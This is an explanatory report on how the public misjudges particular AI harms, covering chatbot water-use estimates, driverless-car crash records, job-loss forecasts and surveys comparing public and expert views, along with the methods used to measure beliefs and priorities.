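# Why the Public Misjudges Particular AI Harms, and Whether Corrections Change Priorities

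## Estimates, concern and priority: what is being measured

Public perceptions of AI harms are the beliefs people hold about the damage that artificial intelligence does now or may do later, including data centers' use of water and electricity, job losses from automation, fraud, accidents and human extinction. Psychologists, political scientists and pollsters study where these beliefs come from, how much they differ from the best available figures, and whether accurate information changes them or changes what people want governments to do. Most of the evidence concerns older subjects such as welfare spending, crime and climate change, while studies of AI are fewer and more recent. People overestimate some AI harms and underestimate others, and for many nobody knows the true figure, so the common claim among commentators that the public exaggerates AI's harms is only partly right.

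Suppose Maria believes that every chatbot reply uses a bottle of water. That belief is an estimate. She might rate her worry about AI's water use 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is her concern. If she wants her state to cap the water that data centers draw, that is support for a policy. A harm's priority is its rank among other harms when people must choose which ones get attention, money or legislation. If a legislator with time for only one AI problem asked Maria which to take up, she might pick job losses and rank water use lower.

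Any of the four can change without the others. If Maria sees a convincing lower figure, her estimate drops, but she worries as much as before because her county is in a drought. A wet winter might calm her without changing her estimate. She could stop worrying and still favor the cap because it costs her nothing. Water could also fall on her list of priorities for an unrelated reason, such as fraud moving above it after a criminal cloned her father's voice to empty his bank account.

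Research on political attitudes gives some reason to expect such partial movement. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments with members of the public and political elites. They found that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even among people whose opinions were consistent beforehand. They used convenience samples, so the finding may not hold as strongly in a whole population.

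The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI and 6% named AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but did not name AI. This doesn't show that they don't care, as the headline claims, because respondents could name only two issues. A voter may think extinction likely and dread it, but still rank paying the rent higher.

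### Being wrong and not knowing

Maria's estimate might be a firm conviction or a guess she made because a pollster asked. *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes informed people, who hold accurate factual beliefs, from uninformed people, who hold no belief on the matter, and misinformed people, who confidently hold a wrong belief. This report uses "misperception" for the last case, meaning a confident factual belief that conflicts with the best available evidence.

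Uninformed people's guesses presumably scatter in all directions and roughly cancel out across a population, whereas misinformed people may all err in the same direction and shift public opinion that way. Misinformed people should also be harder to correct, because they think they already know the answer.

Kuklinski and colleagues tested the idea on American welfare policy, in a telephone survey of Illinois residents. About 300 of them took a multiple-choice quiz on six facts and said after each answer how confident they were. Only 3% got more than half of the facts right. On most items, people who answered incorrectly tended to be more confident than people who answered correctly. For example, 47% of those who correctly put the share of families on welfare at 7% felt very or fairly confident, against 74% of those who put it at 25%. The share of the federal budget that goes to welfare was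 an exception, with people who had it right slightly more confident. Without the confidence question, the quiz could not have distinguished people who were guessing from people who believed their answers. Surveys about AI have the same problem when they record only which figure people choose from a list.

*Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020), a review chapter, distinguishes false information from false beliefs because people can misread true reports and reach wrong conclusions. Maria may have seen an accurate figure for a large data center and divided it incorrectly.

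### What to compare an estimate with

Calling an estimate wrong requires a benchmark, which is a figure or judgement to compare it with. The best benchmark is a measured quantity, such as the water a building draws or the money a treasury spends. If the estimate and the measurement concern the same thing in the same units, a large gap between them is a misestimate in the plain sense.

Even then, researchers must decide how close an answer has to be to count as correct. In the Illinois quiz, between two-thirds and 90% of answers to each item were wrong if only the correct option counted. Kuklinski and colleagues then counted near misses as correct, such as $9,000 for an average yearly payment of $6,000, or 5% for a budget share of 1%. The error rates fell, but nearly two-thirds of people still grossly overestimated the budget share. A misperception deserves more weight if it still appears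 when near misses count as correct.

Records of past events, such as crash reports or layoff notices, are a slightly weaker basis for saying that the public misjudges a harm, because they contain only what somebody noticed and wrote down. Someone who thinks a type of accident has killed fewer people than the records list is wrong, but someone who guesses a higher number may be either exaggerating or allowing for unreported deaths. Records of AI harms can also be wrong about the cause, since a company that blames AI for its layoffs may have had other reasons.

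For harms that have not happened yet, the only benchmark is expert judgement. Researchers cannot check the 27% in The Argument's poll against a measurement or a register, but they can compare it with what specialists think. A wide gap is worth knowing about, though specialists disagree among themselves and can all be wrong. The review chapter notes that definitions of misinformation differ over whether a claim must be demonstrably false or merely lack good support, and a forecast can meet at most the weaker definition. Researchers can therefore say that the public gives a higher probability than experts do, but they do not know that the public overestimates the risk.

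### How to tell whether a fact changed anything

Suppose researchers want to know whether an accurate water figure would change Maria's concern. Each person, including Maria, has two possible concern ratings, Y(1) if they see the figure and Y(0) if they don't. The figure's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but no one can observe both ratings.

An information treatment avoids this problem because researchers randomly choose which people in a large sample read the figure. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in their politics, prior beliefs and liking for AI, so the difference between their average ratings estimates the figure's average effect.

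*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021), a guide to the method as economists use it, recommends also measuring what people believe before and after they see the information. Prior beliefs matter because if some participants start far above the true figure and others far below, the same fact pushes them in opposite directions, and the average can stay the same even when nearly everyone's estimate changes. Beliefs measured afterwards show whether people took in the information.

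In the Illinois survey, interviewers read the six correct facts to another randomly chosen group, whose views on cutting welfare and on a two-year limit to payments did not differ detectably from those of people who had heard nothing. Because the survey lacked the second measurement, Kuklinski and colleagues could not tell whether people had ignored the facts or had taken them in and kept their opinions. So they ran a smaller experiment with university students, presenting the correct information more bluntly. The students estimated welfare's share of the budget and said what it should be. Half of them then heard the real share, which for most was lower than both of their own numbers. The students who heard it supported welfare spending more than the others did. Each group had only about 30 students in the main analysis, and the experiment could not show whether the effect lasted, but it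 suggests that how a fact is presented matters as well as whether people hear it.

Pollsters often simply ask people whether a piece of information makes them more or less worried. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, explain that the answers mislead because many respondents use the question to state their opinion, whether or not it has changed. A person who has always disliked AI may well answer "more worried" after reading that a chatbot reply uses little water, just to say that she still dislikes AI.

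Graham and Coppock checked such answers against randomized experiments. One of their cases was Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, and most Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, the accusation lowered his support among Republicans by about two points on a seven-point scale and made practically no difference among Democrats, who had little support to withdraw. Across ten pieces of information and two parties, direct questions gave the opposite sign from the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons, and *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* does not change that count. Some of the 12 are weaker evidence because an experimental estimate close to zero, like the one for Democrats in the Cornish case, can be positive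 or negative by chance, but the estimate for Republicans was too large for that to be a concern.

When no experiment is possible, Graham and Coppock suggest a better question, which asks people for their present opinion and then for the opinion they would have held had they not known the fact. Its estimates had the wrong sign in only 3 of the 20 comparisons. It still measures what people believe about their own minds, so a randomized comparison remains the stronger test.

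### Four ways to ask about priority

Researchers can easily ask about concern with a rating scale, but priority is harder to measure, and the usual methods can give different answers about the same person. Suppose Maria rates four AI harms, ranks them, and divides $100 of public money among them, then repeats all three tasks after reading an accurate figure for AI's water use. Her ratings, ranking and allocation could give different answers about whether the figure changed her priorities.

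| Harm | Rating (0–10), before → after | Rank, before → after | Share of $100, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 | $40 → $44 |
| Voice-cloning fraud | 8 → 8 | 2 → 2 | $30 → $33 |
| Water use | 7 → 5 | 3 → 3 | $20 → $12 |
| Loss of control over AI systems | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 | $10 → $11 |

The correction cut concern about water by two points in the ratings but did not change the rankings. In the budget, $8 moved from water to the other harms, a change the rankings don't show.

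Ratings, forced choices and budget exercises each give an incomplete picture of people's priorities. With ratings, a person can give everything a 9. In a national survey of American adults, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% favored requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Neither figure shows what people would put first. When the same survey made people choose between two harms, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. This ranks the two harms, but it doesn't show how far apart they are or how they compare with other harms. Asking people to divide a budget does show the size of the differences, but the answers reflect both how serious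 a harm is and how much it costs to address, so a grave problem with a cheap remedy may get a small share.

The oldest measure of priority asks people to name the most important problem facing the country today, and its results depend heavily on the wording. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to different versions of the question (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011). With the traditional wording, 1% named global warming or the environment and 49% named the economy or unemployment. When asked instead which problem would do the world most harm in years to come if left alone, 25% named global warming or the environment and 10% named the economy or unemployment. Because the versions were randomly assigned, the gap comes from the question and not from differences between respondents. Many of the AI harms that people fear most lie in the future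 and cross borders, so the traditional wording will tend to miss concern about them.

A harm can also drop out of answers to the "most important problem" question because conditions improved, even if people care about it as much as ever. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared this question with a version about the most important "issue" and found strikingly similar responses. Even the "issue" answers mostly reflected how bad people thought a problem currently was.

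An issue can rank low and still be rising quickly in importance. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in American polling but had risen in importance more than any other over the past year. A trend is unreliable, however, if the question changed. YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US*, a long-running tracker, used to ask people to rate each issue and then pick one from those they had rated equally important. Since June 2025 it has asked them to choose from the full list, so a jump in any issue across that month may come from the new format.

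## How much water AI uses and what people believe about it

The belief that every chatbot reply uses a bottle of water comes from a calculation by Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who no longer thinks it describes current chatbots. The history of the figure is much better documented than the number of people who believe it.

AI uses water mainly at data centers and the power plants that supply their electricity. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and many data centers remove that heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. The power plants also evaporate water, often far from the data center.

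### How one bottle for 30 replies became one bottle for each

Ren's research group started with a modest estimate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, worked out how much water GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, used to write a reply:

water per reply = server energy × (cooling water per kWh + overhead × power-plant water per kWh)

For Microsoft's average American data center, the estimate uses 0.55 liters of cooling water per kilowatt-hour (kWh), 3.14 liters per kWh at the power plant, and an overhead of 1.17, which is the data center's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches its servers. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 needed about 0.4 kWh to write 100 pages, so the estimate assumes 0.004 kWh, or 4 watt-hours (Wh), for a reply of 150 to 300 words.

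Cooling uses 0.004 × 0.55 liters per reply, or 2.2 mL, and the power plants use 0.004 × 1.17 × 3.14 liters, or 14.7 mL. The total is 16.9 mL, so a 500 mL bottle covers about 30 replies. The amount varies with the local climate and power supply, from 7 mL a reply in Ireland to 48 mL in Washington State. Li and colleagues summarized the result as one bottle for roughly 10 to 50 replies.

In September 2024 the Washington Post published Ren's far higher figure for OpenAI's later model GPT-4, 519 mL of water for a 100-word email. Fortune and many other outlets repeated it. Nearly all of the increase came from Ren's assumption that the email needed 140 Wh, 35 times the energy he and his colleagues had assumed for GPT-3. In the formula, water use rises in proportion to energy.

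That input of 140 Wh per email was almost certainly much too high. The independent researcher Andy Masley points out in *I might have found the specific way* that the servers that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kW, so an email that needed 140 Wh would occupy a whole server for 50 seconds. In practice, such a server answers many people at once and finishes each reply in a few seconds.

Masley also tries to work out how the mistake happened. On a podcast, Ren had described extrapolating from smaller models to GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Masley thinks Ren took the energy use of a model with 70 billion parameters and multiplied it by the ratio of the two sizes. But the leak that gave GPT-4's size also described a design that uses only about 280 billion parameters at each step. The laboratory measurements for the smaller model probably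 also overstated real-world energy use. Masley's corrected range is 0.5 to 2.6 Wh, which would make the published figure 50 to 250 times too high.

This reconstruction is a guess, and Ren gives a different account. He told Sentient, for *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, that the energy figure was a mid-2024 estimate from EcoLogits, an organization that estimates the footprint of AI services. He considered it the best estimate available at the time, but said it "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems." Ren therefore thinks the figure is out of date, while Masley thinks it was wrong from the start. The server check favors Masley, whichever account of the source is right.

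The figure still circulates, although Ren no longer supports it. Marketplace's *A simple AI query uses a bottle of water* (October 2026) credited it to Ren's university and linked to the GPT-3 paper, in which a bottle covers dozens of replies. The full headline attributed all the water to cooling the servers, although the article explains that power plants use water too. In the GPT-3 calculation, power plants account for 87% of the total.

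### What a reply uses now

Google reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (August 2025) that, by its own measurements, the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 mL of water, about five drops. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, points out that the water figure covers only cooling at the data center.

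Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, adds the missing part in three steps:

1. He rounds the energy up to 0.3 Wh, which is 0.0003 kWh.
2. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that the power plants supplying American data centers consume 4.52 liters per kWh on average, and 0.0003 × 4.52 liters is 1.36 mL.
3. Adding Google's 0.26 mL for cooling gives 1.62 mL.

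Li and colleagues cite the same laboratory's figure as 4.35 liters. Using that number and Google's unrounded 0.24 Wh gives a total of 1.3 mL, so the choice of figure makes little difference.

Google's engineers compared their 0.26 mL with earlier estimates of 45 to 50 mL. Ren objected that Google's figure covered only cooling water, while the earlier estimates also included water used by power plants. Masley adds that the engineers used the top of Ren's range instead of his American average of 16.9 mL. A fair comparison is 0.26 mL against GPT-3's 2.2 mL for cooling alone, or about 1.5 mL against 16.9 mL with power plants included. Either way, the newer figure is roughly a tenth of the older one, but Google's comparison made it look nearly 200 times smaller.

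Other current estimates are higher than Google's. Sentient reports that EcoLogits estimates 6.11 mL of water for an email written by ChatGPT 5.5. Ren has given Masley a revised estimate of about 15 mL for an average chatbot reply, including roughly 5 mL used in the data center itself. Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030* cites a UN report's estimate of about 29 mL for a text prompt.

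| Estimate | What it covers | Water per reply | Replies per 500 mL bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3, 150–300 words, cooling and power plants | 16.9 mL | 30 |
| Ren, for the Washington Post | GPT-4, 100-word email | 519 mL | 1 |
| Google | Median Gemini text prompt, cooling only | 0.26 mL | 1,900 |
| Masley | The same prompt, with power plants | 1.62 mL | 310 |
| EcoLogits, in Sentient | ChatGPT 5.5, one email | 6.11 mL | 80 |
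| Ren, revised | Average chatbot reply, with power plants | about 15 mL | 33 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and replies of different lengths. Google also measured its own machines, while outsiders have to infer energy use from what companies disclose. A median can also be far below an average when a few requests use most of the energy. *From Perception to Action* (Patkar, Rani and colleagues, 2026) estimated that, in a five-day trial with 11 chatbot users, the quarter of prompts sent to the most powerful model used 89% of the energy.

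Researchers also disagree about whether to count power-plant water. Li and colleagues want companies to report it routinely. Jonathan Koomey, a co-author of the Berkeley laboratory's report, has come to think it doesn't belong in a data center's footprint, because hardly anyone counts it for other industries. Masley objects to counting water that evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. It makes up about half of the American figure, and most of it would evaporate whether or not a data center bought the power. Whether to count power-plant water should depend on what the figure is for. The usual water figure for a hamburger includes irrigation of the cattle feed, so a fair comparison with a prompt should include water used by power plants, but a town deciding whether to supply a data center mostly needs to know how much water the building itself will draw.

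Whichever estimate is used, an individual's AI use adds little to their water consumption. An average American uses about 1,600 liters a day through food, electricity and household use, by Masley's figure, so 1% of that is 16 liters. Using that much would take about 10,000 Gemini prompts at 1.62 mL each, about 1,000 replies at Ren's 15 mL, or 31 emails even at the discredited 519 mL. People who find a bottle per email shocking are presumably comparing it with what they drink, because they don't see the water used to produce their food.

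### A thousandfold error in Chile

The journalist Karen Hao made a larger mistake in her book *Empire of AI*. Google had proposed a data center in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in the Santiago area, and Hao wrote that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the population. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, divided her figure for the town's water use by the number of residents and got 0.2 liters per person per day, which is less than people need to survive.

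Hao (2025) investigated and published a correction. The Chilean government document she had used labeled the town's water consumption as liters, but the figures were in cubic meters (1,000 liters each). Google's application allowed for 169 liters a second, or 5.33 billion liters a year, which is 1.045 times the 5.10 billion that residents had used. She corrected her sentence to say that the data center could use more water than the entire population, and took responsibility for not checking whether the document's numbers made sense.

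Hao and Masley still disagree about the 169 liters, the most Google would be allowed to draw. Masley notes that a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used about 20% of its limit. He estimates that the Chilean data center would have raised demand on the wider water system, which serves about 650,000 people, by around 3%. Hao replies that any specific lower figure would be speculation because the data center doesn't exist yet, and that operators can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought a 48% increase for three data centers. Her wording, "could use", is accurate for a legal maximum, but a reader who takes it as a forecast will overestimate the likely use, perhaps fivefold.

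Hao also corrected a sentence about global use, which said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Li and colleagues had projected that much *withdrawal*, which is all the water that power plants and data centers take from rivers, lakes and aquifers, including water they put back. Their projection for consumption, the part that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return, was about a tenth as large.

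### National totals and local shortages

Masley argues more broadly that AI is a minor user of water. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the main figures from Masley's essay, *The AI water issue is fake*, in a post of the same title. In 2023 all American data centers, most of which served the ordinary internet, used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day, about 0.2% of the roughly 132 billion gallons the country consumed daily. Masley adds in the essay that about 80% of AI's reported water use happens in generating electricity, as it does for many other industries.

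AI's share of US water consumption will grow. Li and colleagues cite a projection that AI in the United States could consume up to 2 billion cubic meters of water in 2028, including water used by the power plants that supply it. That would be a large increase in a few years, but it is only about 1.4 billion gallons a day, or roughly 1% of current national consumption.

Masley's critics mostly accept the national figures and object to what he leaves out. Their main reply is a Wired story by Molly Taft, which Undark republished. Fengqi You, a professor of energy systems at Cornell, told her that AI's water use was not a nationwide crisis but that new data centers would be "a big problem" in places already short of water. Koomey, who thinks people tend to exaggerate the environmental impact of computers, said that each proposed site needs its own assessment. Experts in Axios' *Water joins energy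 as top AI flashpoint* (2026) took a similar position, including Sarah Porter, who directs a water policy center at Arizona State University. She found the projected demand unremarkable but warned that totals can hide local effects.

The effect of a data center's water use depends heavily on its location. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) cites research finding that the American West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but account for around 70% of the industry's water footprint when each liter is weighted by local water scarcity. Marketplace reports that one very large data center can use up to 5 million gallons a day, as much as a town of 30,000 people. That is a negligible share of national water use, but it could double demand in a small town in a dry region. Data centers also use the most water on hot days, when the supply may already be strained.

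Secrecy makes these local cases harder to judge. Taft reports that a city in Oregon fought a newspaper in court for months to avoid disclosing how much water a Google data center used, claiming the figure was a trade secret. In Chile, Google halted the Cerrillos project after a court ordered it to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer. The country was then more than a decade into a drought, so residents had reason to object even on the corrected figures.

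The two arguments are compatible. A town's wells can run low even if the national share is 0.2%, and a local shortage doesn't mean that an email uses a bottle of water. Someone can be right to oppose a particular data center and wrong about how much water a chatbot reply uses, or the reverse.

Taft and Porter also suspect that much of the anger about water comes from other objections to AI. Taft reads it as a rejection of the idea that AI is worth the resources it uses, and Porter calls worry about water largely a "substitute" for other worries about a fast-growing industry. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* makes the same case. If they are right, people could be very concerned about AI's water use without having a particular amount in mind.

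### What the surveys measured

In May 2023, Verasight's *Most Americans don't realize ChatGPT conversations use water* (2023) asked 1,000 American adults whether they were aware that an average ChatGPT conversation takes about 16 ounces (close to half a liter) of water. Ten percent said yes, 66% said no, and 25% had not heard of ChatGPT. The question presented the figure as a fact, so a "no" could come from someone who had never thought about the matter or from someone who doubted the number. The survey still suggests that few people had picked up the bottle claim by then, but it took place more than a year before the Washington Post article.

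In March 2025, 41% of American consumers knew that AI uses water, and 55% knew that it uses a lot of power, according to Sustainability Magazine's *Ecolab*. Ecolab, the company behind the survey, sells water management services, and the magazine presented the result as evidence that consumers underestimate AI's demand for water. But people who don't know that data centers use water are uninformed rather than mistaken about the amount, and the survey doesn't show whether the others have the amount right.

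The AP-NORC Center is a polling organization that the Associated Press runs with the research institute NORC. Its *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found that 41% of American adults were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel. The center's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026) reported that the figure for AI had risen to 53% by July 2026, and from 38% to 60% among adults under 30. Most adults were also at least somewhat concerned about how data centers might affect their local water supply.

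The comparison with meat is the strongest hint in these polls that concern is out of proportion to the harm. Sentient puts a kilogram of beef at about 925 liters of water, excluding rainfall. That is roughly 60,000 chatbot replies, even at Ren's 15 mL each. But the AP-NORC question covered all environmental impact, including electricity, emissions and construction. People may also worry more about an industry that is growing quickly than about one that has been large for decades.

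Only Patkar and colleagues asked people to estimate quantities, in a survey before their field trial, and they asked about energy. In spring 2025 they recruited 77 people through mailing lists, LinkedIn and emails to chatbot users, most of them in academic or technical jobs. One question was how much energy a ChatGPT query uses compared with a Google search. The paper's figure is about 8 to 10 times as much. A third of the participants said 10 times, but nearly half said 5 times, and a few said twice as much, the same or less.

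Another question was how many ChatGPT prompts use as much energy as one full charge of an iPhone 14. The paper's answer is 30 to 40, which was not among the options. The 22% who chose 20 overestimated the energy per prompt, and everyone else underestimated it. If 20 and 50 count as near misses, 47% were about right, 26% chose 100, underestimating the energy per prompt by a factor of about three, and 27% underestimated it by a factor of 25 or more.

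Patkar and colleagues report that 68 of 77 participants (88.3%) misestimated the energy use. The same number answered 2, 5 or 10 times on the search question, so the 68 seem to include the 25 people whose answer was closest to the paper's own figure. The real error rate was probably lower, and most of the errors were underestimates. The participants were mostly technical volunteers, so the results shouldn't be generalized to the public, but this is the only one of these surveys that tested estimates, and it doesn't support the idea that people usually overestimate.

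The claim that a chatbot reply uses a bottle of water overstates the amount by a factor of at least 17 by any current estimate, and by about 300 on Masley's version of Google's. The claim has spread widely, and anyone who confidently believes it has a misperception. Masley says he keeps meeting such people, but his encounters can't establish whether they make up 5% of the public or 50%. The surveys are compatible with a public in which some people believe the claim, many have never thought about it, and others would guess too low.

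A better survey would ask a representative sample how much water a typical chatbot reply uses, specify whether to include the water used by power plants, and record how confident each person is. Current estimates run from 0.26 to 29 mL, so researchers would have to accept a wide range of answers as reasonable, but they could safely count half a liter as an overestimate.

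## Comparing the public with experts and with accident and job records

Besides water use, road injuries are the easiest AI harm to check against records, because the police and driverless car companies report crashes. Job losses also leave records, but they are much harder to interpret. For most other harms, researchers can only compare the public's views with experts' views, and groups of experts disagree with one another.

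### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77). They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

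The human rate comes from police reports, and Waymo adjusts it in two ways. The federal road safety agency estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to include them. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the first adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

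The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, analyzed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The first figure varied between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

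Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars had problems in 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company said there were no injuries or collisions, so these incidents would not appear in an injury record, even if the driving was dangerous.

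The public sees more danger in self-driving cars than AI researchers do. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, surveyed 1,100 people who roughly matched the German population and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Participants rated short statements about what AI will do within ten years. On a risk scale from −100 (low) to 100 (high), the public rated AI that "independently drives automobiles" at 36, and the experts rated it at −11. The gap was about as wide for AI that flies airplanes.

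These ratings don't show that the public is wrong about crashes. The survey dates from early 2023 (Petrova, 2026, *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*), before Waymo had driven most of its miles. The statement also covered any car that drives itself, and some people may have been thinking of the driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, which still need human supervision. Others may accept that robotaxis crash less often but hate the idea of dying because of a software fault. Anyone who believes that Waymo's taxis injure more people per mile on city streets than human drivers do is mistaken, but fear ratings don't measure how many people believe that.

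### Jobs

Fears about jobs mostly concern the future. In a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 55% of the American public expected AI's effect on employment opportunities to be more negative than positive, compared with 43% of technology experts.

The German survey suggests that the public and experts both expect AI to destroy many jobs but disagree about whether it will create many others. On a likelihood scale from −100 ("will not happen") to 100 ("will happen"), the public rated the statement that AI "destroys many jobs" at 46, and the experts rated it at 57. The public rated "creates many jobs" at −31, while the experts rated it at 16.

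The 11-point gap on destroyed jobs could easily be due to chance, but the second gap, which is more than 45 points, probably is not. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 230 members of the public and 25 experts rated each statement. The experts' ratings varied so much that an average of 25 of them has a standard error of about 13 points.

Employment records so far are mixed. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call center jobs were 5.3% below their December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. Yet the Philippine industry association says contact centers and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*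 (November 2026).

Even a clear fall in call center jobs would not show how many jobs AI had eliminated. Payroll records count the people an industry employs, but researchers can only estimate how many it would have employed without AI. Losses in one industry also would not show whether new jobs elsewhere had made up for them. The claim that AI has already destroyed half of all call center jobs is false, but no record can yet contradict a forecast of far fewer jobs in 2035.

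People also expect AI to affect others more than themselves. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, described in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Both answers can be right, so the gap isn't necessarily wishful thinking. If AI transformed the working lives of 28% of adults, most people would call that a major impact on workers.

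### Where experts and the public disagree

On average across all 71 statements, experts in the German survey rated AI's projected effects as more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more beneficial (15 against −5). They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good or bad. Brauner and colleagues call the overall differences small. The study has since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

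The averages hide much larger gaps on particular harms, and these run in both directions.

| "In 10 years, AI ..." | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 |
| leads to personal loneliness | 26 | −22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 |
| decides who gets an important financial loan | 36 | 68 |
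| prefers certain groups of people | 13 | 67 |

The German public gave higher ratings than the experts did to harms familiar from science fiction, although it leaned toward thinking that AI will not destroy humanity. The experts gave higher ratings to crime, automated decisions about people and favoritism toward some groups. If the experts are right, the public overestimates the chance of losing control of AI and underestimates the chance of discrimination.

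People chose a point on a six-point scale between two phrases and the researchers rescaled the answers, so the scores are not probabilities. A rating of −20, for example, doesn't mean a 40% chance that AI destroys humanity. The survey can show that one group finds an outcome more likely than another group does, but not by how many percentage points either group is off.

Pew's 2025 comparison also found a large gap between experts and the public, mostly over AI's benefits. In 2024, Pew surveyed more than 5,000 members of its American panel and more than 1,000 people in the United States who had published on AI (Loakman and Lin, 2026, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*). The market research firm EMARKETER reports that 69% of the experts thought AI would help the economy, compared with 21% of the public.

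On several harms, though, the public and the experts gave almost the same answers. About 55% of each group worried about bias in AI, and only about one in ten expected AI to affect elections positively. Most people in both groups (59% of the public and 55% of the experts) had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The shared worry about bias contrasts with the German result, where experts found favoritism far more likely than the public did. The Americans reported how worried they were, while the Germans judged how likely something was, and this may explain the contrast better than the difference in country does.

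### Whether experts agree on what matters most

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues tried to get experts to set priorities through a Delphi study. In this type of survey, participants answer in several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The 272 participants came from universities, companies, governments and civil society groups in 37 countries, and answered between September and November 2025.

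For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such harm. The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their averages ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means almost nothing.

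All the experts then picked the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Even the top share was only about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had chosen at random.

The experts' concerns didn't simply follow their estimates, either. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may partly explain this, since participants rated severity only for risks they knew well but chose their top concerns from the whole list. The severity scale may also have left out things the experts cared about.

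The public's concerns partly overlap with this list. In the Quinnipiac poll, more Americans were concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, and the experts' top choice, weapons and cyberattacks, also covers deliberate use by people. But the public's most common worries in the Elon survey were privacy (66%) and employment (55%), and neither was among the five risks that the Delphi panel chose most often. The comparison is loose because Elon respondents could call every effect negative, while Delphi panelists could make only three choices.

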